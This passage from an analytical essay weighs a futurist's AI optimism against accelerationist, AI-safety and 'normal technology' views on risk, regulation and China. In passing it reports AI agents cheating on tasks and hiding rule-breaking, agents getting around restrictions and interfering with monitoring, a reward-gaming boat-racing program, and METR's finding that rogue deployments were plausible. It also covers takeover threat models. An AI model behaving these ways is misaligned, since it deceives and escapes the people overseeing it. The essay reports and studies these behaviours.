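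Gary Bolles, a writer on the future of work who spoke at the 2023 event, put the responsibility on employers. Software automates tasks, he said, and people decide whether the remaining tasks still make up a job. Leyden's example of that struggle was the Hollywood strike, which was then under way, and he could not tell how it would end. The writers went back to work that September, after 148 days on strike, with a contract that limited how studios could use AI.

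The rest of the transition concerns institutions. On charts that accompany Leyden's work at Big Think, one curve is labeled "The Old World Is Dying" and another "The New One Struggles To Be Born". The wording echoes the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who wrote from a Fascist prison that morbid symptoms appear in the interval between the two. Leyden accepts that there are symptoms; in the 2025 interview he described American government as "gummed up", predicted that it would need reinventing, and called the international system behind the climate accords "a complete fail".

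This is a problem for his argument about risk. Electricity became safe because competent people wrote and enforced safety codes. If Leyden is right about the 80-year cycle, AI is arriving just when institutions are least able to do the same. Fiona Ma, California's treasurer, told his guests in 2023 that the state did not know about AI and would support whatever the White House was doing. Officials have had time to learn since then, but learning is harder when their institutions are breaking down.

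Nikola Danaylov, the interviewer who objected in 2026 that every earlier reinvention was "paid for in blood", reports that Leyden had an answer but does not say what it was. The closest thing to an answer in Leyden's own words is his account of the Civil War in the Big Think interview. He says that the slave economy had to go and that its owners would not give it up, mentions the dead, and then describes the homesteads, colleges and railways that followed. This is a plausible explanation of why the country recovered, but it fails as reassurance about AI. It assumes that enough people will survive the bad part to enjoy the boom, as they did after a war fought without any weapon that could destroy the country in an afternoon.

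Danaylov's other two objections are less damaging, and one of them partly helps Leyden. Denmark and Norway put computers into classrooms early and are now taking devices out. This weakens Leyden's hope of an AI tutor for every child, but it also shows two societies noticing a harm and reversing course, as he says societies do. They could do so because the harm was visible and the devices were easy to remove. Danaylov also drew on the historian Ada Palmer to argue that real breakthroughs tend to outgrow old institutions instead of replacing them. If so, there is a good case for repairing today's regulators before trying to build better ones.

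### Time to correct mistakes

Evidence from 2026 bears most directly on Leyden's unstated premise. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks on the question and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year.

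The estimate is rough. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, still finds it alarming. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away. He thinks that if it comes that quickly, it will probably kill everyone, though he allows that the estimates may be wrong.

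There is a reasonable case that AI progress will slow. Fisher and Severini cite economists who found that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years as the easier discoveries run out. But the pace METR measured already reflects any such effect, which would have to get stronger to bring the pace back down. Even at 1.4 times the old rate, the people writing AI's equivalent of the electrical code have less time than Leyden assumed in 2023.

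They may also have trouble seeing what they are regulating. Everyone in the tribe could see a burning hut, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also from METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that models' AI R&D abilities are becoming harder to measure.

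Earlier in the year METR had examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. This conclusion does not show that a rogue deployment occurred, but it counts against the assumption that people will notice trouble early.

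Leyden's best evidence is that AI can speed up repairs as well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. Groups of five agents worked for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and sharing the scores. Their top-scoring methods reduced all ten faults on a test the agents had not seen. The methods the researchers picked for further trials also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

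The agents also did better than people, though under different conditions. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven faults, and the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, sometimes by concealing that they had broken a rule.

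This supports the view that people will solve AI's problems with AI's help, but the support is limited because Chen and colleagues picked faults that already had public tests. They did so partly because people can miss an automated researcher's mistakes when there is no reliable way to check the work. METR's speed-up, too, is clearest on tasks with definite answers. Before the agents could reduce deception, somebody had to notice it, define it and build a test for it, and those steps still take time.

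## How he compares with accelerationists and AI safety advocates

In his main essays and talks on AI, Leyden does not appear to name effective accelerationism, its best-known backer Marc Andreessen, or Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants superintelligence stopped. His opponents are mostly types of people rather than named individuals, such as the naysayer at the campfire and the "right-wing Tech Titans" in the publisher's description of his book. Any comparison with Andreessen or Yudkowsky is therefore an outsider's reading of his texts.

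### Four views of the danger

The best-known early statement of e/acc, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, appeared in July 2022 under two pseudonyms. One of them, Beff Jezos, belonged to the physicist Guillaume Verdon. He and his coauthor argue from thermodynamics that matter tends to arrange itself into forms that capture energy and use it up, and that growing, ever smarter civilizations do this best. They conclude that nobody can stop the acceleration and that people should help it along. They also say they have no particular loyalty to biological life, so they need not count it as a loss if machines replace humanity. Leyden would, since he wrote in August 2025 that intelligent machines should serve human well-being "first and foremost, always and everywhere". The physics is also a poor guide to what people should do, because a tendency in nature gives nobody a reason to want its result.

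Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm, a16z, invests in AI companies, supports a similar policy without appealing to physics. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, which a16z published in June 2023, he calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a "category error". He writes that AI is mathematics that people own and control, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. His argument is close to Jerry Kaplan's, which Leyden relied on, and it has the same weakness.

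Andreessen also reasonably asks what evidence would prove the worriers wrong. The agents that worked around their restrictions in 2026 bore out one of the worriers' smaller predictions, but nobody would be alive to report the result if a test confirmed their prediction of extinction.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, make that prediction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, so training produces drives that nobody chose. In one of their analogies, evolution gave people a taste for sugar because it carried energy, and people then invented sweeteners that carry none. They argue that a superintelligence with similarly skewed drives would use the world's resources to satisfy them, and humanity would not survive. The analogy makes it plausible that an AI's aims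 will differ from the ones its makers intended. It does much less to support Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty that the difference will be fatal if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods.

Jack Clark is much closer to Leyden in temperament. He too was a technology journalist before he cofounded Anthropic, and he calls himself a technological optimist. But in an October 2025 speech, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", he said he was also deeply afraid and called AI "a real and mysterious creature". He recalled a 2016 OpenAI experiment in which a program learned to play a boat-racing game for points. It stopped racing and drove its boat in circles, on fire, because hitting the same targets repeatedly scored more. Clark worried that developers still specify goals imperfectly, while the systems pursuing those goals grow more capable and have begun to help build their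 successors.

Clark remains optimistic. *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) includes a lecture on how to deal with AI's success and a story about what a good outcome might look like. His colleague Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also combines optimism with concern about AI's risks. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says it is "deeply unclear" whether society is mature enough for the power it is about to receive. He also complains that neither accelerationists nor safety advocates have given people something inspiring to fight for. Leyden has spent several years trying to do that, so Amodei's complaint is a point in Leyden's favor.

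Leyden may seem closest to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is in the same class as electricity and the internet, a comparison Leyden also makes. They also doubt that AI will escape human control. But they are calm mainly because they expect people to adopt it slowly. Factory owners took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and companies to take decades too, especially where mistakes can kill. That would leave time to apply ordinary engineering safeguards, such as monitoring AI systems, limiting their access and building in ways to shut them off.

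Leyden also says that electricity took 40 years, but he expects AI to spread faster because he thinks the groundwork is done. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the hard part is changing organizations, and Leyden's own description of American government as "gummed up" supports them. But if he is right about the speed, he can't rely on slow adoption, which is their best reason for not worrying. Their safeguards also depend on AI agents not interfering with monitoring, and two of OpenAI's agents have done so.

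The columnist Matthew Yglesias has observed that most AI optimists are really "superintelligence skeptics". The description fits Narayanan and Kapoor. Leyden is more unusual, because he expects AI to remake civilization within the century, yet in 2023 he said any danger from superintelligence was decades away.

| Question | Leyden | Andreessen | Yudkowsky and Soares | Clark | Narayanan and Kapoor |
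|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is loss of control? | Decades away, if ever (2023) | It's a category error | Nearly certain with superintelligence | A real danger of unknown size | Unlikely with ordinary safeguards |
| How fast to go? | As fast as possible | As fast as possible | Stop | Continue, with more openness | Adoption will be slow anyway |
| What should government do? | Shield developers (2023); spread the gains (2025) | Stay out of the way and help beat China | Ban superintelligence by treaty | Require disclosure before a crisis | Make society resilient |
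| Who should gain? | Everyone, through a redesigned economy | Everyone, through markets | Everyone, by staying alive | The public, which should have a say | The public, without concentrated power |
| Who is in the way? | Backward-looking politicians of both parties | Regulators, experts and the AI risk "cult" | Companies and countries that race | People who treat AI as a simple machine | People who want drastic controls |

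### Regulation and liability

Leyden sounds most like an accelerationist when he writes about regulation. In 2023 he warned against constraining AI too much "at this early stage of great promise". He also reported, with evident sympathy, young founders' fear that premature rules would favor big companies. Andreessen makes the same point with a comparison to Prohibition. Sincere reformers, the "Baptists", make the moral case for a law, and "bootleggers" profit from it. His example is the 2010 banking reform, after which the largest banks got larger.

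That is a reasonable warning about badly written laws, but it doesn't show whether a danger is real. It can also be used to discredit almost anyone. When Clark published his speech, David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of stoking fear to get regulation written in its favor. Both Anthropic and a firm that invests in AI startups have a commercial interest in AI policy.

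Leyden modeled his 2023 proposal, a liability shield for developers of beneficial AI, on Section 230 of the 1996 telecommunications law. Section 230 is a poor model because it protects a company from responsibility for other people's words, whereas a chatbot composes its own. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the provision, said in 2023 that it did not cover generative AI.

Protecting only the positive uses of a general-purpose technology is also hard. The same model may help one customer design a vaccine and another design a germ. A shield that covers both removes a reason for the developer to check its customers. If it covers only the vaccine, a court would probably have to decide after an accident which kind of use it was, which Leyden wanted to avoid. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill with a more careful version in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from some lawsuits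 when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, provided the developers publish information about how their models work and where they fail. A law like that could include both Clark's transparency and Leyden's shield.

Leyden does not seem to have repeated the liability proposal. By 2025 he was asking government to do more, but on the economy rather than safety. In his May 2025 talk he called for "some intervention to make it work for everybody".

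Andreessen was moving in the other direction politically, though his view of AI doesn't appear to have changed. He supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and Trump in 2024. According to *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants*, from the advocacy institute TNI, he says he made up his mind at the White House, where Biden officials told him they meant to pick two or three large AI companies and regulate them closely. In 2025 his firm helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that began with more than $100 million to spend on candidates friendly to the AI industry.

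### Who gains and who is in the way

Andreessen expects markets to spread the benefits of AI. He argues that better tools make workers more productive, which raises wages and lowers prices, and that people then spend their savings on new things that others must make. If AI takes those jobs too, he expects the cycle to repeat. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, from October 2023, he cites an estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, and rejects a universal basic income because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals". He also says that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and calls those preventable deaths "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) described the manifesto as a defense of "infinite growth and libertarian capitalism".

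Andreessen's argument about wages, like Leyden's farming example, depends on new work that still needs people. Without that work, people would have no wages to spend on the new products. Leyden differs most clearly from the accelerationists in not relying on the market to share the gains. He writes that Americans must "fundamentally rethink" how to share AI's wealth among workers and across society, and in his May 2025 talk he imagined a more equitable kind of capitalism. But he names no tax, payment or ownership scheme that would achieve this, and says only that the old playbooks won't work.

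Leyden argues that politicians will act because AI will hit college graduates and the upper middle class, who have money, connections and access to the media. Globalization, he says, hurt factory towns with little influence. He expects the people AI affects to demand "something big", perhaps in time for the presidential campaign that begins in 2027. But his argument leaves open what they will ask for, and they may use their influence to protect only their own jobs.

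The coalition he hopes for leans left. In *The Missing Tech Case for How We Create an Era of Abundance*, Leyden (2025) urged Democrats who want government to build more to ally with technologists. These Democrats took the word "abundance" from a book by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, and he thought they underrated how much AI could lower the price of college or medical care. He told his San Francisco audience that if a tenth of the country changed sides, a 50-50 split would become a 60-40 majority that could govern for decades. The podcast Keen On America summarizes his view as the claim that Trump is unintentionally creating a long-term Democratic majority. Leyden says his description of the majority he expects "is not a prediction."

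Leyden has some evidence that the tech industry's most outspoken figures do not speak for its workers. Fortune (2025) reports that nearly seven in ten Silicon Valley voters opposed Trump in 2024 and that many tech workers were disillusioned with their bosses' turn to the right. The publisher makes a stronger claim in its description, that most tech workers would support changing the economic system. Votes against Trump don't show that, and some of those workers own valuable stock, which gives them a stake in the current system.

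The wider public is a harder problem for a "tech-positive majority". Semafor's *The year tech started losing* describes how local anger about data centers turned candidates in both parties into AI skeptics during the 2026 campaign. One of them, William Lawrence, is a progressive Democrat in Michigan and would be a natural recruit for a left-of-center coalition, but he built his campaign on opposing data centers. Leyden's interview with Nikola Danaylov that May covered the "strange Anglosphere pessimism about AI". That pessimism is easier to understand in a town that expects a nearby data center to raise electricity bills and bring few jobs. So far, much of the anger is pressure to build less, though Leyden could answer that it is the pressure for change he predicted.

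### China

Andreessen ends his June 2023 essay with a plan to make American and Western AI dominant everywhere, including inside China. "We win, they lose," he writes. Leyden traveled to China in September 2025 and then wrote *The China Factor in The Great Progression of the Next 25 Years*, in which he urges America to get beyond the idea of a cold war. He would let China lead in clean energy, since it made 70% of the world's electric cars in 2024. Americans would buy China's cheap equipment but keep a backup industry at home.

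This cooperation excludes AI, where Leyden thinks a democracy must lead. His reasons are partly personal. In 1989 the Chinese police arrested him in Tibet for photographing a protest. When he returned to China, officials scanned his passport at every train station, and a woman in Shanghai told him that WeChat had banned her for three months over mild complaints about the government. He expects AI to keep the Communist Party in power for the next 25 years. In the August essay he also dismissed the idea that a "global committee" could work out the way forward, because such bodies move very slowly.

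Leyden and Andreessen want different relations with China but much the same AI policy toward it. Leyden's case for hurrying is weaker than Andreessen's, because he also writes that top-down control will probably prevent China from leading the world in AI. If he is right, America has time for some delay. He has other reasons for speed, including the pace of the technology and his view that the country is adrift, but neither requires skipping a safety test.

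He also overlooks a form of cooperation that his own outlook makes easier. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was short and could not be enforced, but it required neither trust nor a shared political system. An AI that nobody can control would be as dangerous to Beijing as to Washington, whichever country built it.

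### What AI safety advocates could accept

Most safety advocates could support much of Leyden's program, including cheap solar power, a fairer distribution of wealth and a tutor for every child. Even Yudkowsky, in a 2023 essay for *TIME* that called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, said he might exempt systems trained only to solve problems in biology. Many of the benefits Leyden promises in schools and offices might not require AI far more advanced than what already exists. He treats speed as part of his program, but a country could adopt today's systems quickly while taking longer to build more powerful ones.

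AI safety advocates would object to Leyden's timetable and to the liability shield, though for different reasons. Clark wants AI companies to disclose more about their systems so that rules exist before a crisis. Amodei goes further and argues that competition makes it ever harder for companies to concentrate on keeping AI under control, and that "the only solution is legislation". The engineer Glenn Lockwood quotes this passage in his notes on the essay. Yudkowsky and Soares think disclosure is far too little. They want an international authority to monitor any collection of more than about eight of the most powerful chips of 2024, and they want governments to be ready to destroy a data center that defies the authority.

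Leyden would probably respond to the treaty with what he has already said about global committees. He could fairly add that such strict monitoring would need surveillance powers much like those he fears in China. In his texts, he gives no comparable reply to Clark or Amodei, who share his hopes and ask for laws that a single country could pass. His 2023 remark about having decades to deal with AI overlords doesn't answer them, since both expect very powerful systems much sooner.

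Safety advocates could also borrow an argument from Leyden. He prefers American AI to Chinese AI because an open society "can course correct over time", while a surveillance state built on AI might never be able to. Safety advocates fear an AI system that would take that ability away from open societies too. Anyone who wants to defend that ability against the Chinese Communist Party also has a reason to ask, before a company releases a more capable agent, whether people could still switch it off.
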